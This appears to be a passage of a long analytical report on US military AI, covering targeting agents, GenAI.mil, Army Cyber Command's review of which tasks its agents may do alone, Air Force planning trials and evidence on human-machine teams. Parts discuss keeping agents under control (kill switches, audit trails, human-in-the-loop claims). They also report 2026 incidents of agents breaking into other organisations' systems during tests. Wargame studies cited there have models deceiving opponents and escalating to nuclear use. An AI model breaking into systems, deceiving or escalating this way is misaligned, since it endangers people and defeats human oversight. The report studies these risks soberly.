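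The rejection rate would be the most useful of these. If it were close to zero, either the proposals were very good or approval had become a formality, and an investigator would have to examine the strikes to know which. CSIS goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because it gives figures for speed but not for quality.

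On 9 March, without waiting for such figures, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. He wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of how the services connect their sensors and commanders. The budget request for fiscal 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

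### Options within seconds

In Maven's public demonstrations, a user starts the process by clicking on a detection and asking what could strike it. On 25 June 2026 the department announced a tool in which AI agents will start it instead. An agent is a program that carries out a series of tasks for a user without waiting for an instruction at each step. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners.

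The department stressed that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". A commander will make the choice, but from a list the agents have drawn up, and only when the agents flag something. This is level 3 or 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer narrows the options or suggests one. Suppose the agents look at 10,000 developments in a day and bring the commander five. No person sees the decisions to leave out the other 9,995. Most of those omissions would be harmless, and staff officers have always filtered what reaches a commander, but a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and why.

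Officials also described the human role in different ways. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said human judgement would be "at the center of every targeting decision". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that the department meant to keep people in "supervisory roles", which is a weaker promise. It also reported that the first uses would be military decision-making and predictive targeting.

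The department promised rigorous testing during development and fielding, but its announcement included no results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports the claim alongside doubts from Vishal Sikka, former head of the software company SAP. Sikka argues that a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces, so it can't correctly do a task that needs more calculation than that. The argument is weaker against an agent that can pass arithmetic, such as working out which aircraft is nearest, to ordinary software. It applies better to open-ended tasks such as weighing a dozen conflicting reports.

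Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about a "confident" agent "running without a leash". An intelligence security official in the department, who was outside the programme, described great enthusiasm for building agents and said governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### The "AI-first" memorandum and GenAI.mil

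On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, the artificial intelligence strategy of the Department of War (2026), that ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It launched seven projects, including Agent Network. Hegseth wanted staffs to rebuild each process as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to their existing work.

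The memorandum reverses the usual order of function allocation. Fitts and his successors began with a task and asked whether a machine should do part of it, whereas a staff following the memorandum begins with the machine and has to justify keeping a person. Hegseth did not mention human judgement. He told his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which presumably means AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by law.

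The memorandum's two funding incentives will probably matter more than its slogans. Hegseth tied future funding mainly to how much people use an AI tool and how it affects missions, and he ordered a funding review of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Usage is easier to measure than mission effect, so officials will be tempted to judge tools mainly by usage. The review also discourages units from testing whether their staff works better without the software.

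The tool most staff encounter is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial chatbots. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that it began with Google's Gemini, later added models from OpenAI and xAI, and had 1.2 million users by April. The Pentagon has mandated its use, so the number of users is poor evidence that people find it helpful. In March Google added a tool that lets staff who can't program build their own agents for unclassified work, such as turning meeting notes into a list of actions.

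Pentagon staff had built more than 100,000 AI agents, according to Williams in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*. The agents handled about 25,000 sessions a day and took over what staff called "boring" work. That averages one session per agent every four days. The average is rough because staff were adding over 20,000 agents a week, but it suggests that many were experiments their makers soon forgot.

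Officials describe the results mostly through anecdotes. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that the 100,000 agents had helped offices cope with the Iran war after a resignation programme had shrunk their staff. He said he told one short-handed team that owed Congress a report to do its best with GenAI.mil, and that about a week later the team called the result its best report in five years. That was the team's own assessment, and nobody has reported what Congress thought of the report.

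Calling a task "dull" can overlook what people learn by doing it, as with reports to Congress. The department sent Congress about 500 mandated reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, so the burden is real. But an official who drafts a report has to find out what the programme has been doing, and one who edits a machine's draft may not. If Congress requires a report partly to make somebody check on the programme, having software write it can lose some of that benefit.

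Captain Ryan Hetrick leads the task force that helps units build such tools. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, he said in November that an agent built in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, made for the football World Cup, had cut the writing of a short incident report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures measure only time. The US Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* is more informative because it also reports accuracy. It describes a tool that reviewed the security records of a food management system in about five minutes, where a human expert would have taken a week, and was 89 per cent accurate. A reviewer who doesn't know which findings are wrong has to check them all, and the comparison with the expert's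 week should include that time.

CSET studied how software could speed up ammunition resupply and air mission planning, and found that much of the data sits with individual units in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. Somebody has to clean up that data, or persuade another office to release it, before software can take over the dull work. Hegseth's memorandum is strongest on this problem, because it gave offices 30 days to catalogue their data and made them justify any refusal to share it.

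### Secrets and code

The department is testing whether software can help with the dull work of reading old documents and the judgement needed to decide whether they contain secrets. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system for classifying information. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which are the first rulings that something is secret. Until now, hundreds of specially designated officials have held the power to make these decisions, and the Air Force has blamed their outdated tools for frequent errors and over-classification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper.

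Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thought automation could reduce mislabelling, since most information isn't very sensitive. But he worried that an enemy can assemble a secret from several documents that are harmless by themselves. A program that checks one page at a time will miss such combinations, and a faster program will release the documents sooner.

The department has a written rule for AI-generated code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat anything an AI writes as "unverified input", put it through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand, and remain accountable for it. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. The rule divides work by how serious a mistake would be, as Parasuraman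 and colleagues recommended, and a programmer can apply it without guessing what machines are good at. It suits code especially well because developers can test a program before anyone relies on it, whereas a staff officer can't test a strike before it is carried out.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

The command that defends the Army's networks has gone furthest in asking, task by task, what software may do alone. Its analysts had a dull job much like that of Maven's analysts. They searched huge volumes of network records for signs of an intruder. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), the command's own account, describes a tool that finds a possible threat and presents it to a soldier, who assesses it and decides how to respond.

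The newer agents do more than search. In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, eight to ten people who build and train agents for jobs the command's soldiers hold, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August the task force had agents playing the attacker in security tests, and 17 agent-based teams were hunting through the network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). In October the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said the task force had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents.

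The idea of a formal review came from an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes how 14 technology executives worked through an imaginary Pacific crisis in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense reported that Eubank came away wanting what he called a "risk acceptance continuum" to set out how much risk commanders would let agents take.

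In the review, each agent now gets a work role and the training record that goes with it, roughly as a soldier would. It operates first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network, and then on real missions while a person watches. When it makes a mistake, the task force retrains it, as Eubank explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). Staff meet every day to set its limits and ask whether a person or an agent should answer for a given risk. A governance board then decides whether the agent may do a particular task unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Eubank said in August that no agent had yet been allowed to assume risk on its own.

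This way of allocating work has advantages over a list of human and machine strengths. The command judges a particular agent on a particular task, so it can change its decisions when the software changes. It can let software sort alerts and keep the decision to shut down a server. It also has someone whose job is to ask which tasks to hand over. The Defense Science Board found that most designers of autonomous systems had no such person.

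The comparison between a software agent and an apprentice has weaknesses. A soldier who has handled fifty intrusions well will probably handle the fifty-first sensibly, even if it looks odd, but software may not. The Defense Science Board had no way to measure this brittleness. Retraining can also change how an agent behaves on tasks it had already passed. Copies of one agent will tend to share its faults, whereas soldiers on a team make different mistakes.

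Eubank's description of the human role is unclear. In August he described people as "in and on the loop". MeriTalk (2026) reported that on 12 October he said "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop" and that every machine team checked in with its human team daily. A daily check could mean that people see the results only afterwards, which would put them on the loop at best.

Eubank said an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. That speed makes checking after the fact more likely over time. Each day's output would represent three months of one officer's work, and even if checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, the officer would need more than a week to check it. The command could assign more checkers, check a sample, or ease the checking on tasks where the agent has a good record. The review is designed to permit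 the last option, whose value depends on how good that record is.

### What the review rests on

Almost all the public evidence comes from the command itself. Eubank said in October that none of the agents had "strayed", and credited tight limits on what they may do, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That is reassuring about the limits, but it gives the board little help in predicting what will happen when it removes one. The command has not published error rates by task, the standard an agent must reach before it may work alone, or any task the board has refused.

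The few performance figures come without false alarm rates. The US Army's *Forging the Future* gives a prototype monitoring tool an 87 per cent success rate in detecting malicious activity, and in October Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate for its monitoring platform at roughly 90 per cent. At the sentry post, the false alarm rate mattered as much as the detection rate. Here, an agent with permission to act could block a legitimate user or program in response to each false alarm.

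The people who build, train and judge the agents also all work for the same general, under a department that measures adoption and speed. Pugh told the October conference that the Army couldn't "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". An outside tester would be a useful check, particularly after the incidents in 2026 in which agents from leading AI companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Just Security called those incidents warning shots, evidence that loss of control is already happening in cyber work. They are less directly relevant to Army Cyber Command, which has avoided the companies' most advanced models, partly because of their cost. Its agents may therefore be less able to escape, though perhaps also less able to do the job.

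An agent's record of good behaviour is also a poor guide to what it will do if an enemy takes it over. Eubank admitted in April that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in working out how to defend its own AI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). An Army official later told DefenseScoop that a network full of vulnerable agents would be worse off than before, because attackers could target them.

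The review will soon be harder in Project Griffin, which is meant to let agents respond to an attack within limits set by a human operator. The operator would decide in advance, like Work's missile-defence crew, and might see each action only afterwards. The Army planned to choose two companies for the project on 16 October, and asked for an audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the same command also wants an offensive tool that works with minimal human oversight, but nobody has reported a working version.

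The board could sensibly start with actions that can be undone with the undo function. An agent that wrongly blocks an address on a firewall does little harm if a soldier can reverse it a minute later, so the command could hand over that task on fairly limited evidence. Disconnecting a headquarters in the middle of an operation would need stronger evidence, because restoring the connection doesn't make up for the orders that failed to arrive.

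## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

Elizabeth Frost, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory who studied a year of the service's trials of planning software, expects human-machine teams to "outperform any person or machine working independently", according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. Robert Work expected the same in 2015. If a machine working alone does better than a team, the department would need some other reason to keep the person, such as law or ethics.

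To test whether people and machines do better together, researchers need to score the person, the machine and the team on the same task. They call it augmentation when the team beats the person alone, and synergy when it beats both the person and the machine. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, because a person can improve by copying a better machine. The National Academies committee expected no synergy unless people could understand and predict the software, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and intervene in time.

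### Centaur chess

Work's favourite evidence came from chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary PCs won a $20,000 tournament against supercomputers and grandmasters, as Breaking Defense reported. In this form of the game, called centaur chess, a person consults chess programs but chooses the move. Work considered the result a bigger deal than the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which he said everybody had thought was a big deal.

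In a 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a narrower lesson than Work did. He credited the amateurs' skill at running their programs rather than at chess, and concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten both a strong computer and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. This is encouraging for armed forces, which are good at training people to follow a process.

The example is out of date. The programs of 2005 made mistakes in long-term planning that a person could spot. The best engines are now rated around 3,600 and the best human players about 2,850. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a player who overrules a modern engine is almost certainly choosing a worse move.

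Correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, is the closest thing to a current test. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. The players still choose the openings and decide which positions get more computing time, so they may add a little, though this would be hard to see because a well-played game is probably a draw anyway. But nobody can now point to a result like the one in 2005.

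Work would presumably reply that war isn't chess. He told his 2015 audience that automated systems use algorithms "based on old data", while the United States faces "a thinking adversary that is changing strategies all the time". An enemy also hides its forces and doesn't follow fixed rules. These are good reasons to expect people to remain useful for longer in war than in chess, but they don't show that people are useful now, or for which tasks.

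### What the experiments found

The most thorough evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers gave 370 measurements.

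They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64, so augmentation was common. The table compares teams with whichever member did better alone, which is the test for synergy.

| Experiments | Team against its better member (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
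|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a fixed set of options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work such as writing) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the machine alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Machine better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creation tasks could be zero, since its confidence interval includes zero, and only 34 of the measurements came from such tasks. MIT Sloan's (2024) statement that teams "showed much potential" in creative work is therefore more favorable than this evidence supports. However, the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant.

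The last two rows matter most for the department, and a study described by Vaccaro and colleagues helps explain them. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake after seeing a program's prediction. The program alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The same researchers then had people classify pictures of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate program. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and the two together 90 per cent.

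If the person and the program made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds, so a team could have done better than either alone at both tasks. The difference lay in what people did when they and the program disagreed. On this assumption, the team's score of 69 per cent on the reviews means that people settled about 60 per cent of the disagreements correctly, fewer than if they had always sided with the program. With the birds, they settled about 86 per cent correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

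If they are right, a person adds most when the person is already the stronger member of the team. As software improves, it will overtake people at more tasks, and more teams will fall in the bottom row of the table. A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published after the meta-analysis's cut-off, fits this pattern. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 for those without it, while the model alone scored around 90.

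The average may not apply to every military team. The results varied enormously between experiments, and the type of task and the members' relative skill explain only part of the variation. The comparison is also stricter than a commander's actual choice, because it measures teams against the better member, and a commander often can't know beforehand which member that will be. The meta-analysis excludes tasks that neither member can do alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the task, as in function allocation. The gain in those experiments was 0.22, but with so few measurements it could easily be due to chance.

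Practice may matter too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that the few that gave people feedback on their performance tended to show synergy, particularly if the software also explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explanations alone. Ryseff had gone further and warned that explanations make people defer to software without making the team more accurate, because people learn from an explanation how the software reached its answer, but not how to find the right one. He wanted soldiers to learn how a machine behaves by working with it repeatedly, as they do with each other. The re-analysis supports that advice, but only weakly, because so few of the studies gave feedback.

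Feedback is easy to arrange when the task is identifying a bird, but a staff officer who rejects a plan will hardly ever learn whether it would have worked. Exercises can supply some of this feedback if somebody also plays out the rejected plans, but they rarely have time for that.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The department's best-documented trials are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software companies and an Air Force coding team build small programs that help air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In 2026 the Air Force also ran a larger version, called MASH, which linked several of the programs.

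| Trial | Task for the software | People without the software | With the software, or the software's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against a target or in a rescue | Baseline run | Teams decided seven times faster, and the software gave three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
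| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write whole courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, with 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes for one task | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one captain's estimate |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their usual tools, then did similar but not identical scenarios with the new software, according to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Because everyone used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could have ruled this out by giving half the crews the software first. The battle managers had also spent the sprint telling the developers what to change, so they were testing tools fitted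 to their own habits.

Estimates of the speed gain in DASH 2 differ widely. Colonel Ohlund told reporters that recommendations came 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude's figures, 8 seconds with the tools and 16 minutes without, imply a gain of 120 times. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and calculated a gain of 400 times. One of the battle managers recalled that the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16. These figures may measure different things, but none includes the time a person needs to read the options and choose, which is what matters in a fight.

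The number of solutions makes this problem worse. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager with three minutes for each problem would have about 0.6 seconds to review each solution. The software ranked its answers, so in practice people would have looked at the top few and relied on the ranking for the rest.

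The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) rated the accuracy of the DASH 2 software "on par with human performance". It also predicted that one adjustment would have raised one program's valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, but nobody had yet run the adjusted version. Claude was more cautious and said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a day with cloud in the way. He blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better.

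Only a person who knows the weapon will notice a mistake like that. The DASH 2 scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites. One of the battle managers, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He could still choose well among Air Force weapons, but with the others he would have been in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews.

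DASH 3 produced the most striking result. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part with seven software teams. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, and the people's 48 per cent. It is fair to ask how a group of professionals could get half their plans wrong. Ohlund gave most of the answer himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

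- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave them an hour. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data beforehand. People forgot some of it under pressure, and the software did not.
- The company behind the 97 per cent tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its program could use.
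- The networks and data were unclassified substitutes for the ones that battle managers use at work.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the typical result for people, and the Air Force has published neither the other tools' scores nor the best crew's. It graded the plans itself, and its own researchers, from the 711th Human Performance Wing, had gathered the data on operators in DASH 2. The scores may still be right, but officers who want to buy such software decided what counted as viable.

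The trial's most important gap was the weather, which the simulation couldn't fully include, so staff announced events such as a closed airfield themselves. The infrared mistake in DASH 2 involved the weather, so DASH 3 couldn't properly test whether the developers had fixed it. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

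Even a perfect version of this comparison would not test Frost's claim, because the published figures for DASH 3 compare people with software and include no score for plans they finished together. Taken at face value, the 97 and 48 per cent figures and the meta-analysis suggest that the battle managers would have made the best tool's plans worse by editing them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, had the opposite impression, calling some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She may have used a weaker tool, or plans that counted as viable may still have needed a good deal of work.

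The 2026 trials have not filled the gap. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia estimated that five or six tasks could be done in the time of one, but this describes speed, and Ohlund said the analysis was unfinished. Quality deserves more attention when programs use each other's output. If three programs are each right 90 per cent of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

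Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the squadron's veteran operators wrote the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement partway through, and that Air Force software measured each run as it happened. She gives no results. The service has been running these sprints for more than a year, and comparing the team's finished plans with the software's unedited ones would take very little extra work.

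### AI in the cockpit

Dogfights can be scored more clearly. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew F-16s against each other in a simulator that scored the fights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in the simulator by five fights to none.

The rules favoured the software. The simulator gave it the other aircraft's exact position, which a real fighter would have to work out from its sensors. The aircraft had only guns, while real fighters carry missiles and try to shoot from far away. The program also won by flying straight at its opponent and firing as they closed, which pilots may not do in training because they could collide. That risk might be acceptable in a war if nobody were aboard, so this advantage was only partly unfair.

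DARPA and the Air Force moved to real aircraft with the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, software flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A ready to take over, but did not need to during the dogfights. Officials announced the tests in April 2024 without saying which aircraft had won. The score hardly mattered for their purpose, which was to find out whether software that learns by trial and error could follow the safety rules.

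Neither trial measured how well a human-machine team performed. DARPA hoped that software would handle the close fight while the pilot managed the wider battle, but that works only if the pilot leaves the software on. In an earlier DARPA test described by The War Zone, a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same problem in civilian studies, where some people ignore good advice because they dislike automation. They also found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people rely too much on the machine.

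In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tried a different division of labour. Centaur, a program made by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen fighter through long-range engagements and signalled when the pilot should fire. In the centaur chess Work described, by contrast, the person chose every move.

### Thinking of options

The department's division of labour leaves creativity to people, which in war includes thinking of options. Mucheberger's experience in DASH 2 is evidence against leaving that to people alone. When he needs to investigate something, he said, his mind goes straight to a particular Air Force reconnaissance plane. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk, and a program that checks every sensor on a list would not overlook it out of habit. For him, the point of the software was to suggest things "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of".

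It does need the list, however. All the options in these trials came from the forces and weapons described in the briefing, and most of the 6,000 solutions presumably differed only in which aircraft carried which weapon. A creative officer might have protected the drifting ship by hiring a nearby merchant vessel to tow it away. Nobody has reported whether a person or a program proposed such a plan, and judges marking plans as "tactically valid" might not have known how to mark it. The trials therefore show that software is much better at searching through known options, but they provide very little evidence about inventing new ones.

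Vaccaro and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why teams do better at creation tasks. These tasks usually need both an idea, which people may be better at, and a lot of routine detail, which software can fill in as well or better. A staff could apply this by having an officer sketch the plan and software work out the fuel, timings and routes. The department's Agent Network instead leaves the commander to pick from a fixed set of options, which is the kind of task in which teams did worse than the better of the two alone.

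Having everyone draw ideas from the same source is also risky. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with the model's ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more alike. A single headquarters benefits from this trade-off. But if every headquarters uses the same model, their plans may start to look alike, and an enemy with access to a similar model could guess at them. An officer's unusual idea is more valuable in that situation than in an experiment that rates each story separately.

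### Weighing and forecasting

Judgement can mean the right to decide, which is a question of law and policy. It can also mean skill at weighing uncertain evidence, which may or may not be a human strength. DASH 3 is a poor test of that skill. By Ohlund's account, people did badly largely because they were overwhelmed and forgot what they had read, so they might have scored much better with an ordinary searchable copy of the briefing.

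Ryseff argues that software may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image but won't understand why they are there or what their commander has probably been told to do. People, he argues, know such things from experience that no data set fully records. This was a reasonable description of image-recognition software in 2024. Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of military history and can guess at a battalion's purpose, as intelligence staff now ask them to. Ryseff's claim that machines will "never" understand which adversaries to defeat is a prediction, and the record of similar predictions about chess is a reason for caution. His narrower point about missing data still holds, because a model can't use what a liaison officer heard in conversation unless somebody enters it.

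Forecasting is the best place to measure judgement, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a continuing contest between language models and people, including "superforecasters", who have unusually good records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026. If the projection was right, superforecasters have lost their lead or soon will. Models may have been better than a typical staff officer for some time.

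Software can also help people forecast. In a 2024 study of nearly a thousand people by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, those who could consult a language model made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than those who had a weaker model that offered no predictions. A version that the researchers had told to reason badly helped about as much, so perhaps people gain from arguing with an assistant even if its advice is poor. The gain is augmentation, but it doesn't prove synergy, which would mean that people and the model together did better than either alone.

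These questions are about public events with clear outcomes, such as elections and prices. A commander more often has to predict how the enemy will respond to a move nobody has made yet, using reports the enemy may have planted. People and software have few past cases to learn from. People may be better at this than software, but neither has scores that would show it.

Ohlund said he wants future DASH events to give operators "complex, ambiguous problems" in which they must weigh trade-offs and there is no perfect answer. That would be a much fairer test of judgement but much harder to score. When there is no right answer, the assessors' opinion becomes the standard, and plans that resemble what they would have done are likely to win. The Air Force could reduce this problem by hiding from the assessors which plans came from people, and by having a skilled opposing team play against each plan.

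### Language models in wargames

A wargame tests judgement better than a planning exercise does because the opponent can respond. Several research groups have used language models as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, built up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

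Those models are old by now, and the researchers had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts playing through a fictional crisis between the United States and China with language models simulating the same teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed in detail, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the choice of model and the task setup, which should worry a staff officer who gets a firm recommendation after asking a question only one way.

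Newer models seem to play with more sophistication but no more restraint. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three recent models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. They tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what the other side believed, but none chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing badly. Never seeing a case for backing down would be poor judgement in an officer, however clever his other moves.

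These wargames don't establish that people have good judgement in a crisis and models don't. Human players also know that nobody will die, and some play recklessly. There has been no real nuclear exchange to compare either with, so "too aggressive" can only mean more aggressive than the experts were. Different instructions can also change a model's behaviour, so one set of games doesn't establish what a military version would do. The results are still a reason not to use a general-purpose model as an adviser without testing it on the kind of crisis it will advise on.

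The Air Force intends to use AI players heavily. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the service asked industry in November 2025 for systems in which software agents represent "every entity" in a game and play against people, against each other or alongside people. Eliahu Niewood, who heads the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said a year later that it would use the same tools for both the American side and the enemy's. This makes sense for some purposes, because a game with human players takes days and happens once, while software can play it a thousand times and show which plans fail most often.

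Niewood admitted that the service doesn't really know how to build the confusion and missing information of real combat into its wargames. He thought AI might help by supplying "personas of commanders and operators". Retired general David Deptula suggested that this would be particularly useful for simulating China, which has not recently fought a major war that Americans could study.

Lamparth and colleagues found that telling the models to play people with particular characters made no significant difference, even for extremes such as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. The models' simulated team discussions were also implausibly harmonious. Newer models may be better at staying in character, and the Air Force can test this by asking people who know a real commander to pick his persona out of several. An officer who plays many times against a persona that hasn't passed such a test may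 mostly learn how to beat a language model rather than the commander.

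## What work is left to people, and how well can they do it?

The Air Force's planning trials measured how quickly people and software could produce a plan. They left out the people who keep a machine running, go through what it collects and step in when it goes wrong. The armed services have needed more of these people as they have bought more machines. Some of the new jobs are as dull as the old ones, and people tend to be bad at the most important one, which is catching a reliable machine's rare mistakes.

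### How many people an uncrewed aircraft needs

In 2012 the Defense Science Board reported that the Air Force considered manning its unmanned aircraft its most critical staffing problem. The task force's chart counted the people behind one patrol, meaning a single aircraft over an area around the clock. That generally takes three aircraft in the theatre and a fourth at home for training, according to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, which gives these figures from the chart:

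| Jobs behind one round-the-clock patrol | Predator | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 76 | 108 |
| Analysts who go through the video and other data | 52 | 96 |
| Pilots and sensor operators | Under 15% of the total | Under 15% of the total |

The task force wrote elsewhere that a Predator patrol took about 170 people. If so, no more than 25 of them flew the aircraft or worked its camera, and the patrol needed more than 40 people for each of its four Predators. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft therefore removes very few jobs. These figures don't show that drones use more people than crewed aircraft would for the same work, because crewed aircraft also need maintainers, and analysts for their pictures.

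The task force blamed the numbers partly on haste. The services had rushed demonstration aircraft into war, used them in ways the designers had not intended, and added staff to fill the gaps. The designers had also given little thought to which mental tasks a computer could take over.

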